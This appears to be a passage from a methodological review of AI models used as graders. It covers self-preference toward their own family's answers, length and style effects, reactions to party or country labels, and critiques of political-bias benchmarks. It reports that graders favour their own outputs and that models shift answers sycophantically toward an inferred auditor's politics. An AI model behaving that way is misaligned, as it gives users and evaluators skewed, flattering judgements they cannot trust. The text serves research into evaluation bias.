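(The first difference reflects rounding.) All four families scored higher with a grader from their own family, by an average of 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4).

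Quality can still confound the result if a grader detects strengths in its own family's answers that other graders miss. But in a logistic regression, the coefficient for same-family answers rose from 0.270 to 0.301 after controls for quality, length and similarity of style were added. Adding human verdicts also changed the coefficient little, from 0.370 to 0.382, in the smaller set of pairs that had them.

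The human check is not very strong, because the two people whose labels it used agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs. When they agreed, the panel matched their verdict 57% of the time, compared with 42% for always giving the most common verdict. The panel's graders were not especially good, and stronger ones may behave differently.

Changing the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons, and in 78.8% of those by Gemma's grader. The study counted these reversals as ties, which removes the advantage of coming first but also shrinks any measured family preference. Among pairs with a consistent winner, the family effect was 21.1 points. That isn't a corrected estimate, because those pairs may be unusual and come disproportionately from graders less affected by order.

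### Why graders might favour familiar text

Graders may favour text to which they assign high probability. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability that the grader assigned to each answer's tokens. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for same-family answers and −1.38 for others, so a typical token was about twice as probable in same-family text. Adding this measure to the regression reduced the same-family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116, equivalent to a fall in the odds advantage from about 35% to 12%. The remaining advantage was still distinguishable from zero.

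This doesn't show that predictability causes 61% of family preference. Coefficients in a logistic regression can change when a variable is added, even without such a causal link, and predictable text may also be clearer. A better test would vary the predictability of answers while keeping their quality the same. Pombal and colleagues also found a weaker link with predictability than with answer length or the grader's ability to recognise its own text. But they studied yes-or-no verdicts on separate criteria, and the cause may differ between tasks.

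Chen and colleagues tested the effect of style more directly by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" or "humorous" style. In one comparison, Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points with the attractive style. Qwen 2.5 7B's fell from 8.4 to 5.9 with the humorous one. Style therefore seems to explain part of the effect, although rewriting may also have reduced real differences in quality. The researchers checked that the meaning had changed little, but answers with the same meaning can still differ in clarity.

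They also found less self-preference after training two models on the same conversations, but the paper gives conflicting figures for the comparison models. In a further analysis, a grader's internal attention to its own answers was higher than another grader's attention to the same answers. This is consistent with self-preference but doesn't establish a cause.

### Pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for self-preference among answers of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. This matching is only approximate, since the two graders' scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54.

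Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. Its self-preference score was how often it chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline. The baseline was how often it chose a designated answer both times when other models had written both answers. Eight models scored above zero, nine below, and three close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, choosing its own answers in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 19.3% against 42.2%.

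Four of the 20 models were close to chance even at picking the better of two clearly unequal answers, so their bias scores mean little. The other models' scores are also harder to interpret than Yang and colleagues suggest, because subtracting the baseline does not seem to remove general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, although they say it does. Suppose a grader always chooses the longer answer and writes the longest answers itself. It would choose its own answer in 100% of pairs, but it would choose the designated answer in only 50% of baseline pairs, where that answer is equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one. Its self-preference score would be 50 points, even though it judges only by length. If it wrote the shortest answers, its score would be −50. Claude's negative score could therefore reflect a preference for a different style.

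Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy on four of the models with high self-preference. The grader chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on most of these criteria won. This was meant to stop one stylistic impression from deciding the whole comparison, as in the halo effect. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but by 69.9% for LongCat, so the average reduction for the other three was below 20%. Asking the grader to explain its reasoning first sometimes increased self-preference slightly.

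### When length and style are part of quality

A long answer may deserve its high score, just as a grader's own answer may. One answer about the minimum wage may be long because it covers the effects on small firms, and another because it repeats every point. Only the first should gain from its length on a completeness scale, and the second should lose points on a conciseness scale. On a left–right scale, length alone should not affect the score.

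To test for a length bias, Spiliopoulou and colleagues added each answer's length, relative to other answers to the same prompt, to their regression. The model graders gave longer answers higher scores, but this association almost disappeared once the regression included human scores, so the graders were rewarding length about as much as people did. Adding length also barely changed the estimates of self-bias and family bias.

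This null result is useful, but it can't rule out a length bias that people share. In other data, a length bias could also hide self-preference. Suppose a grader adds 3 points more than people do for every 100 extra words, and its own answers are 100 words shorter than the rest. An analysis without a length term would then miss a 3-point bonus that the grader gives its own answers.

Controlling for length without human scores can remove a model's real advantage. The adjustment estimates what the scores would be if both models wrote equally long answers, so model A loses some credit if it writes more because it includes information that users need. Researchers should therefore report results both with and without the adjustment. Limiting the length of answers, as Chen and colleagues did, is simpler, but it changes how the answers are elicited and may penalise a model that would normally give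 more detail. A more direct test of length bias is to cut only the repetition from long answers and have the grader score both versions.

Style is harder to control because a single number rarely captures it. Awuni and colleagues measured it by the similarity of text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning and general style. This measure did not predict graders' choices, but the researchers say that it misses features such as lists and hedging. Some stylistic features are also part of an answer's quality. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, for example, though excessive bold type probably doesn't help readers. For a persona such as "formal", style may be what the researcher wants to measure, and removing it would make the scores useless.

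### Null results and the size of the effects

A grader's measured bias on one task is weak evidence of its bias on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself when judging code, showed no clear self-preference on HealthBench (a ratio of 0.93), and chose its own answers unusually rarely in the study by Yang and colleagues. The Llama 4 graders also had ratios below 1 on HealthBench (0.71 and 0.80).

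A grader's agreement with human raters can also differ between model families without showing that it favours one. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) told 162 people that they were using a stronger or weaker model than they were, or described the model accurately. GPT-5 then scored the images, messages and humorous acronyms that participants had made with GPT and Claude models. Its rank correlation with human raters was 0.301, about the same as the raters' correlation with one another (0.298). But the correlation was 0.483 for work made with Claude and 0.179 for work made with GPT, which was not distinguishable from zero.

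By this measure, GPT-5 was therefore less accurate on its own family's output. Correlations don't measure whether it was too generous, and this one may have been lower because the GPT work varied less in quality. A bonus for GPT would probably have had little effect on the study's main comparison. Each of the three descriptions applied to equal numbers of GPT and Claude users, so the bonus would have raised all three averages similarly.

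Comparisons between models from different families don't have this protection, and small biases matter when the models are close. Most average scores in *Play Favorites* fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and the gap of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about as large as the self-bias that Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured. Awuni and colleagues compared their 6.7-point family effect with the gaps between models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking of chatbots by length-controlled win rates. The effect was larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten, and the median gap was 1.09 points. This comparison is only a rough guide to scale, because a win rate against a fixed opponent is a different quantity from the family effect.

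The 6.7-point figure may also overstate the effect of replacing a neutral grader with a related one, because for any pair of families the "other three graders" include one from the rival family, which may favour the rival. If every grader gives its own family the same bonus and is otherwise neutral, that bonus is 6.7 × 3/4, or about 5 points. Replacing a grader from model A's family with one from model B's would then move the result by about 10 points.

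Using several graders reduces the problem if they come from different families. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five graders on IFEval reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. In the crossed panel, 18.5% of outcomes differed between a balanced set of graders and a set in which one grader shared a family with one of the two models being compared. When GPT-5 grades a close contest between a GPT model and a Claude model, it is worth repeating the grading with a model from neither family and reporting both results.

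## Political leaning in human and model graders

A grader with no ties to any of the models it scores can still favour one side of politics. The error takes three forms. The grader may have a shifted midpoint, so that every answer scores too far to one side. It may react to a label, such as the name of a party, author or country, instead of the text. Or it may be stricter with one side, giving a right-wing answer a more extreme score than an equally partisan left-wing one. (On a quality scale, unequal strictness means lower marks for equally good arguments from one side.)

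Suppose three answers belong at 30, 50 and 70 on a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right), and the answer at 70 comes with a note that a conservative think tank wrote it. Three invented graders score them:

| Grader | Left answer | Balanced answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted midpoint | 35 | 55 | 75 |
| Stricter with the right | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Reacts to the label | 30 | 50 | 80 |

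The left and right answers should average 50, but all three graders' scores average 55, so a researcher can't tell from the average which error occurred. Subtracting 5 points from every score corrects only the grader whose midpoint has shifted. A researcher has to remove the label or attach it to a different answer to tell the other two graders apart.

### Party labels and human raters

In 2018, Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer tested whether party labels affect how human coders judge political statements. They took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and removed all references to the party that wrote each one. They then named one of four parties at random, or none, so that "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might become "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." Ten people read the statements and marked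 each as positive, negative or neutral/unclear. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) describe this experiment and repeat it with language models in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*.

The Green label multiplied the odds of a more positive mark by about 3.3, and the label of the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ) cut them by about 60%. The labels of the centre-left Social Democrats (SPÖ) and the centre-right People's Party (ÖVP) had no detectable effect.

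When a phrase is as vague as "modern and objective," the party label helps a reader who wants to know what the party will do. But a coder who uses the label gives a score that partly reflects their view of the party. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to measure what the text expresses, which is what claims about chatbots are usually about.

Raters' own politics matter too. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge the slant of answers from 24 language models to 30 political questions. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people compared anonymised answers head to head, making 180,126 evaluations. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that the raters perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

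Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. They saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven. But both groups ranked xAI's models second for left-leaning slant. The raters' party therefore affected the size of the measured slant more than its direction. If, hypothetically, Democrats placed a model 5 points left of neutral and Republicans placed it 20 points left, a panel with equal numbers of each would average 12.5 points, and a panel that was 70% Democrats would average 9.5. Readers can't interpret such a figure unless the study publishes the make-up of its panel.

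Agreement between the parties is better evidence of a left-leaning slant than either party's ratings alone, but it is still evidence about perception. Hall told Harrison that users may not see a factually correct answer as neutral, and that one they do see as neutral may be wrong. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, so part of it came from how the answers were written. Hall also said in 2025 that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately, which is a reason not to replace this kind of survey with a model grader's score.

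### Labels in model graders

In an early study, *Exploring the Jungle of Bias* (Jenny, Billeter and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 rated speakers in US presidential debates. Being a Republican correlated at −0.43 with the overall score for arguing well, and the correlation ranged from −0.17 to −0.47 depending on the question's wording. GPT-3.5 may have marked Republicans down for their party, or the Republicans in the sample may have argued less well by its criteria. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that varies the party label on the same speech, because each speech in the transcripts has only one speaker.

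Vallejo Vera and Driggers could separate them, because they gave each model grader all 200 Austrian statements under all five conditions. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B at temperature 0, ran each condition ten times and took the majority label. The table gives the effect of each party's name on the log odds of a more positive mark, compared with no name:

| Party named | Human coders | Model graders |
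|---|---|---|
| Greens | 1.18 | 2.37 |
| SPÖ (centre-left) | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| ÖVP (centre-right) | −0.09 | −0.40 |
| FPÖ (far right) | −0.92 | −2.93 |

In matching analyses, the Green label raised the chance of a positive mark by 22 percentage points for human graders and 45.6 points for model graders. The increase for model graders was 13.9 points in a simpler analysis that ignores differences between statements.

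Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party labels affect models more than people. Part of the difference may be statistical. This kind of regression measures effects relative to the residual noise in the marks, so if people's marks are noisier, the same shift in judgement produces a smaller coefficient. Noise can't easily explain the SPÖ result, though. Even if it halved the coefficient, from the models' 1.10 to 0.55, the human experiment was probably precise enough to detect the effect.

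The labels also changed how well GPT-4o agreed with the human coders. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for statements with the SPÖ label and 0.37 for those with the FPÖ label. A validation study that used only unlabelled or centre-left texts would not have shown the lower agreement.

All four models are now old, and later experiments have had more mixed results. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral write 4,800 statements on 24 sensitive topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0% to 100% under ten source conditions, giving 192,000 ratings in total. The statement was attributed to a person, a person from France, China or the US, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name, or was shown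 without a source.

All four graders gave lower agreement ratings when the source was described as "a person from China". DeepSeek's average fell by 6.2 points compared with no source. On international politics, it fell by 24.4 points, while Grok 2's fell by 14.2 and o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's fall of 4.5 points could have been chance. Labels for AI authorship had much less effect, with "an LLM" changing average ratings by less than a point in either direction.

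Individual cases suggest that this happens because graders penalise statements that don't match the views expected of the author. DeepSeek scored a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 similarly lowered its score for a defence of public healthcare from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American.

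The Austrian labels instead moved the scores of ambiguous statements towards the party's known position. A label can therefore move a score towards the stereotype or lower the score of a text that departs from it. On the war in Gaza, attributing statements to a Chinese source even raised DeepSeek's agreement slightly (by 1.2 points). No fixed correction could cover all these cases, so hiding the label is safer than adjusting for it.

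Germani and Spitale measured agreement rather than left–right position, and the effect also occurs outside politics. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a business plan scored 12 to 13 points higher when the backer named in the prompt was Peter Thiel or Elon Musk rather than an unknown person. Source cues can also bias people more than language models, as they did for judgements of logical fallacies in *Label Over Logic?* (2026).

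### Hiding country names and changing the grader

Researchers can run the same test on their own graders by hiding the labels and grading again. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) did this in *Poli-Bias*, a study of how seven open models analyse international conflicts. Each pair of prompts described the same act, such as an attack by one country on another, with the two countries' roles reversed. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two answers on five dimensions, including loaded language and the assignment of responsibility. It scored each dimension from 0 (no inconsistency) to 3 (significant inconsistency), for a total of up to 15.

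The models treated pairs in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, less evenly than fictional or uncontested pairs. The difference in average scores ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma 4 31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5 122B. But a grader that leans for or against Russia might rate one answer as biased and the other as fair, which would also create a difference between contested and fictional pairs.

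When Abboud and colleagues masked the country names in a subset of the prompts and answers, Claude's scores hardly changed. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement between masked and unmasked scores was 0.97, compared with 0.99 when Claude regraded the unmasked versions. But masking lowered the scores for contested pairs by 0.20 points more than those for fictional pairs. If that figure applies equally to every model, the effect of names on Claude's scores could explain about 40% of Gemma's difference but less than 10% of Qwen's. A high correlation between masked and unmasked scores is therefore not quite enough to rule out grader bias, and studies should also compare the change in scores with the effect they report.

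A second grader, GLM-4.7, also scored every pair. Its scores were 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude's for each model, but it ranked the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.93). The intraclass correlation was 0.89 for consistency and 0.74 for absolute agreement, as expected when graders differ mostly in severity. The two graders' scores led to the same conclusion in 19 of 21 statistical comparisons.

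Two people independently scored 50 of the pairs. Abboud and colleagues chose half of these at random, and on that half weighted kappa was 0.81 between the two people, 0.69 between Claude and the people, and 0.66 between GLM-4.7 and the people. The other half were picked for maximum disagreement. Across all 50 pairs, kappa fell to 0.50 for Claude and 0.33 for GLM-4.7, but only to 0.75 between the people. The model graders seem good enough for comparing averages, but their scores on single difficult pairs are much less reliable.

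Masking names only tests whether a grader reacts to the names. An answer may still identify a country in other ways, and masking does not remove a grader's bias against a particular legal argument.

### Midpoints and unequal strictness

A shift in a grader's midpoint can produce two results that look like separate errors. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they recognised 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones. A shifted midpoint is enough to produce this gap, even if the models are equally skilled and strict on both sides. For example, if "far left" means below 20 and "far right" means above 80, a grader that places everything 15 points too far left will still label an article that belongs at 10 "far left", but it will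 give one that belongs at 90 a 75 and label it "right". To distinguish a shifted midpoint from unequal skill or strictness, researchers need to measure the size of the error at several points on the scale, not just the share of correct labels.

The direction of the error can also depend on the subject. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT label news articles as left, centre or right. They subtracted the number of leftward errors from the number of rightward ones and normalised the result, so that positive values mean mostly rightward errors:

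| Grader | Elections | Race and racism | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.23 | −0.52 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek | +0.20 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| Gemini | +0.15 | −0.61 | −0.12 |
| GPT | +0.48 | −0.09 | +0.23 |

The same graders placed articles too far right on elections and, apart from GPT, too far left on race. The values for GPT on race, and for Qwen and DeepSeek on immigration, were not distinguishable from zero. A grader could look unbiased over a mixture of topics because its errors on each topic cancel out, and a chatbot's measured leaning would then depend on how many questions the researcher asked about each topic.

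However, the measure as published counts a right-leaning article labelled "centre" as a leftward error but leaves out a left-leaning article labelled "centre". A cautious grader that labelled every article "centre" would therefore appear to make only leftward errors. Gemini's wrong labels were "centre" more often than any other grader's, so at least some of its apparent leftward bias may be caution. The values also depend on how many left-leaning and right-leaning articles each topic has.

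Topics may also influence graders through tone. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) estimated how much an article's sentiment towards its topic affected the ideology graders assigned to it. Models without special training regularly showed larger effects than expert human annotators, and training on the task often brought the effects closer to the human level. Chatterjee concludes that models may get the direction of such effects right on partisan topics but not the size. A model grader might therefore score a warm answer about trade unions too far left, even if it recommends no policy.

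*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends measuring a grader's errors against trusted labels separately for each class of text, because average accuracy can hide errors that distort later analysis. For a left–right scale, this means reporting the average error for left-wing, balanced and right-wing answers.

### Four graders and two encyclopedias

A large study can estimate each grader's shift without human scores, but only relative to another grader. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, compared articles on 1,394 politicians from 145 countries in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model Grok writes. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored every article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). This is a scale of favourability rather than of left and right. The political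 analysis comes from relating the scores to experts' ratings of each politician's party. For each encyclopedia, they fitted

score = baseline + effects of the party's ideology + grader shift + error

with Mistral's shift set to zero. The others' shifts were:

| Grader | Shift on Grokipedia | Shift on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Grok | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek | −0.04 | +0.03 |

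Claude found much more favourable bias than the other graders, rating only 25% of the articles neutral, compared with 86.9% for DeepSeek. Its shift is larger for Grokipedia than for Wikipedia, so it doesn't cancel when the two are compared. Combining the shifts with the two baselines gives each grader's estimate of how much more favourable Grokipedia is than Wikipedia to a politician whose party is average on every ideological measure. The estimate is 0.27 points for Claude, 0.16 for Grok, 0.15 for Mistral and 0.08 for DeepSeek. The direction is the same for all four, but a study using only Claude would have reported a gap more than three times as large as a study using only DeepSeek.

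The strongest political result is that Grokipedia favours politicians of the economic right. Its articles scored 0.22 points higher for each standard deviation a politician was further to the right, while Wikipedia's scored 0.005 points lower. Grader bias towards right-wing politicians is an unlikely explanation, because it should have raised their scores in both encyclopedias.

However, the regression gives each grader one shift per encyclopedia and assumes it is the same for politicians of every ideology, so it can't detect whether a grader is stricter with articles praising the right than with articles praising the left. Adding a term for each combination of grader and ideology would test for this. There is also no check against human raters, so it is unclear whether Claude overestimates favourable bias or the other three graders underestimate it.

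### PoliticsBench

Most political studies that use model graders include no texts with a known position. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, at least included three. They put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over police cameras, and had Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet score the answers on ten traits. Five traits count as left-wing, including egalitarianism and collective responsibility, and five as right-wing, including respect for tradition and authority. Each trait gets a score s from 0 to 20 and has a weight w, which is positive for the left:

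total = Σ w × (s − 10)

The total runs from −100 (right) to +100 (left), the reverse of the direction used so far in this section.

To test the graders, Khetan and Khetan had them score a clearly left-wing answer, a clearly right-wing one and a balanced one. The averages were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5. If the balanced answer belongs at zero, the scale is shifted 15.5 points to the left, and the simplest correction subtracts 15.5 from every model's total. The study has two tables of totals, which differ, possibly because they average over different stages of the role play. The correction gives:

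| Model | Main total | Recentred | Total in the trait table | Recentred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 38.6 | 23.1 | 22.3 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek | 37.3 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT | 29.1 | 13.6 | 24.5 | 9.0 |
| Gemini | 28.4 | 12.9 | 14.2 | −1.3 |
| Claude | 24.8 | 9.3 | 27.6 | 12.1 |
| Grok | −7.8 | −23.3 | −17.8 | −33.3 |

After recentring, the left-leaning models in the main results still lean left, but less strongly. Claude loses more than half of its lean, and Llama loses about 40%. Two versions of Qwen, not shown, also remain on the left. In the trait table, Gemini's lean disappears, and Claude and Llama switch order, with Claude now further left. Grok's original total in the main results was not distinguishable from zero, but its recentred total of −23.3 would be a clear lean to the right.

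Whether the correction is valid depends on what caused the 15.5, which can't be determined from three control answers. The graders or the rubric may have a political lean, or the "balanced" answer may be slightly left-wing.

The rubric alone could produce a shift of this size. One of its left-wing traits is "nuanced pragmatism", with a weight of 0.875, and one of its right-wing traits is moral certainty, with a weight of −1. A perfectly balanced answer that is as nuanced and as uncertain as possible would get 20 and 0 on these traits. If it got 10 on the other eight, its total would be

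0.875 × (20 − 10) − 1 × (0 − 10) = 8.75 + 10 = 18.75

even with flawless graders.

The same two traits can explain why the right-wing control was further from the balanced one (77.8 points) than the left-wing control was (34.6). A dogmatic left-wing answer loses points for its certainty and lack of nuance, so it can reach at most 62.5, while an equally dogmatic right-wing answer can reach −100. The right-wing control may also have been more extreme. Khetan and Khetan instead take the difference as a sign that the graders penalise right-wing answers.

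Style affects the models' scores in the same way, so a model that hedges more is scored as more left-wing even if its positions are no further left. In the trait table, nuance and certainty together contribute 6.7 points to Claude's total, 1.0 to Llama's and −7.7 to Grok's. Without these two traits, Claude and Llama would be almost level, at 20.9 and 21.3.

Finding the cause would take dozens of balanced answers and some design changes. Researchers could write a mirror image of each answer, with the left-wing and right-wing positions swapped. If a pair's scores still averaged well above zero, an accidental slant in the original text wouldn't be the cause. Dropping the traits for nuance and certainty would show how much the rubric contributes. People from both parties could also apply the full rubric, and if their scores averaged zero where the model graders' averaged 15, the model graders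 would be the cause. Khetan and Khetan suggest pairing each scenario with its opposite, and reversing the scale so that +100 means right, in case graders favour higher numbers.

The grading was not blind either. In the published example, Grok's answer describes its values as "forged in xAI's truth-seeking forge", which graders could use to identify the model. Removing the model's name from the prompt would not have hidden its identity, so researchers also need to search the answers for such clues.

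### Politically mixed panels and assigned personas

Khetan and Khetan chose their three graders to balance one another, since in early tests Grok was furthest right, GPT-4.1-mini furthest left and Claude in between. Balancing the panel is sensible in principle, but they ranked the models by the answers they wrote, and a model that writes right-wing answers does not necessarily grade from a right-wing position. The scores for the balanced answer had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. If that figure describes the spread between graders, the three applied nearly the same standard despite being chosen for their different leanings.

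High agreement between graders can hide a bias they share. Suppose three graders place every answer 12, 10 and 8 points too far left on the scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right). An answer that belongs at 50 gets 38, 40 and 42. The graders put all answers in the same order and differ by at most 4 points, yet their average is 10 points off. Adding a fourth grader that scores 2 points too far right only reduces the error to 7 points. The weighted kappas of 0.84 to 0.91 in *PoliticsBench* therefore don't rule out a large shared error.

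Such shared leanings are plausible, because developers train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways. In Germani and Spitale's study, the four models came from developers in the US, China and France, yet they agreed with one another's statements more than 90% on average when the sources weren't labelled. Germani and Spitale take this as evidence against ideological polarisation among models. It may be, but models with the same lean would also agree, and the models had written all the statements themselves. Similarly, Grok rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia, which is evidence against simple self-preference but not against a standard of neutrality that all four graders share. Vlahos and colleagues go too far in concluding from this that the patterns can't be an artefact of rater bias.

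A mixed panel of graders is more useful for checking a ranking than for correcting bias. If graders with visibly different standards all place model A to the left of model B, the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of grader. If they disagree, the average merely reflects how many graders of each kind the researcher included. To find out where the panel's midpoint lies, researchers need an outside reference, such as scores from equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing people, reported separately for each group.

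The closest evidence suggests that telling one model to grade once as a liberal and once as a conservative won't produce a politically balanced panel. This evidence comes from models that answered survey questions after learning who was asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, models' answers moved far from their default when the questioner was described as a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation. When the questioner was described as a researcher at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, the answers were nearly the same as those given to an academic with no stated politics.

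If assigned personas work similarly, averaging their scores would create a new bias. Suppose a grader gives an answer 45 by default, 47 as a liberal and 37 as a conservative. The average is 42, which is 3 points further left than the default score, and nothing shows that it is more accurate. The personas could also lead the grader to imitate a stereotype of each side instead of how its members judge texts. Researchers could test this by comparing each persona's scores with the scores real liberals and conservatives give the same answers.

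## How grader error affects published scores of model personas

Some published claims about a model's politics or character would hold up with almost any competent grader, but others depend heavily on which grader the researchers used. Large differences between average scores are usually reliable, and small ones less so. Percentages and rates can change even if a grader is harsher or more lenient by the same amount on every answer.

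### OpenAI's bias scores

OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts for its test of political bias, covering 100 topics with five wordings each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, graded the answers of four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 instant and GPT-5 thinking itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o had a worst-case score of 0.107 and o3 had 0.138. OpenAI reports that the two GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than the older models.

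For scores this low, a 30% reduction is only 0.03 to 0.04 points. Since GPT-5 thinking graded its own answers, self-preference of that size could explain its entire improvement. Pombal and colleagues put GPT-5's bonus for its own answers to medical questions at 4.6 points out of 100, which would be 0.046 on OpenAI's scale. The bonus may be smaller or absent on political questions, but nothing OpenAI has published rules it out. Re-scoring all 2,000 answers, 500 from each of the four models, with another developer's grader would be a small job.

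The grader and the newer models may also share a standard. OpenAI based its reference answers on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and based the rubric on those answers. It built the test for both training and evaluating models, but doesn't say whether GPT-5's training used these scores. If it did, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid the faults this grader detects but not the ones it misses.

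The 30% figure also depends on the grader's severity. Suppose an older model scores 0.10 and a newer one 0.07. If the grader scores every answer 0.03 too high, the true scores are 0.07 and 0.04, and the reduction is 43%. If it scores every answer 0.03 too low, the true scores are 0.13 and 0.10, and the reduction is 23%. The difference between the models is 0.03 in all three cases. Because OpenAI's reference answers score above zero, the right zero point is uncertain, much like the midpoint in *PoliticsBench*. Reporting how far each model's score is from that of the reference answers would be clearer than a percentage.

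OpenAI used the reference answers to check the grader's accuracy while revising the grader's instructions, but it reports no figure for agreement with human raters. A grader tuned on a set of answers tends to score those answers accurately. The reference answers also represent OpenAI's idea of objectivity, so they mostly test the low end of the scale. They can't show whether people would see any difference between answers scored 0.14 and 0.07.

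OpenAI also found that charged liberal prompts made all four models it tested less objective than charged conservative prompts did. This consistency doesn't rule out grader error, because GPT-5 scored every model. If GPT-5 grades answers that escalate a left-wing complaint more strictly, the same pattern would appear in all four. The liberal prompts may also be more provocative. Human raters from both parties could check the grader's strictness by scoring pairs of answers that escalate left-wing and right-wing complaints equally.

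OpenAI estimates, from a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, that less than 0.01% of answers show any sign of political bias. As OpenAI acknowledges, this is partly because few people ask politically slanted questions. If one answer in 1,000 were political, nearly 10% of the political answers could be biased without contradicting the estimate. OpenAI also doesn't say what score counts as a sign of bias. Even reference answers don't score zero on its scale, so a stricter grader could raise the rate many times over.

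### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the first answer was better, the second was better, or both were similarly helpful. The accompanying documentation, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, counts a pair as even-handed if Sonnet gives "similarly helpful" a probability of at least about 0.5.

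| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Sonnet scored two competitors slightly above both Claude models, so the scores show no obvious self-preference. Sonnet could still have inflated the Claude scores, in which case the competitors' real lead is larger. Anthropic treats the top four models as about equal and concludes that Sonnet 4.5 is more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4.

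To check the grader, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 grade the answers to 250 of the prompts. Opus's even-handedness verdicts matched Sonnet's 94% of the time, and GPT-5's matched 92% of the time. In a similar comparison, human raters agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic concludes that models grade more consistently than people.

The conclusion about consistency is plausible, but the percentages are less impressive than they look. The six scores in the table average 89.5%, so a grader that called every pair even-handed without reading any of them would agree with Sonnet about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.76 between the two Claude graders and 0.55 between Sonnet and GPT-5. Anthropic warns that most pairs belong to one class and considers human agreement a better yardstick than the raw percentages. But the 85% describes how often people agreed with one another, and no published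 figure shows how often they agreed with Sonnet.

An overall agreement of 92% can also hide a large disagreement about one model. If two graders disagree on 30% of the pairs from one model and 3.6% of those from each of the other five, the average disagreement is 8%. Something like this may have happened with Llama 4, which had the biggest gap between the two graders' results, according to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*.

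Anthropic's researchers read the answers and traced the graders' disagreement to two kinds of pair, which GPT-5 sometimes accepted and Sonnet marked as uneven. In the first kind, one answer did the task and the other only remarked that the issue was complex and that people disagree. In the second, both answers were helpful but one was clearly better argued or organised. The two graders had the same rubric, but Sonnet gave more weight to whether both sides got answers of similar substance and quality.

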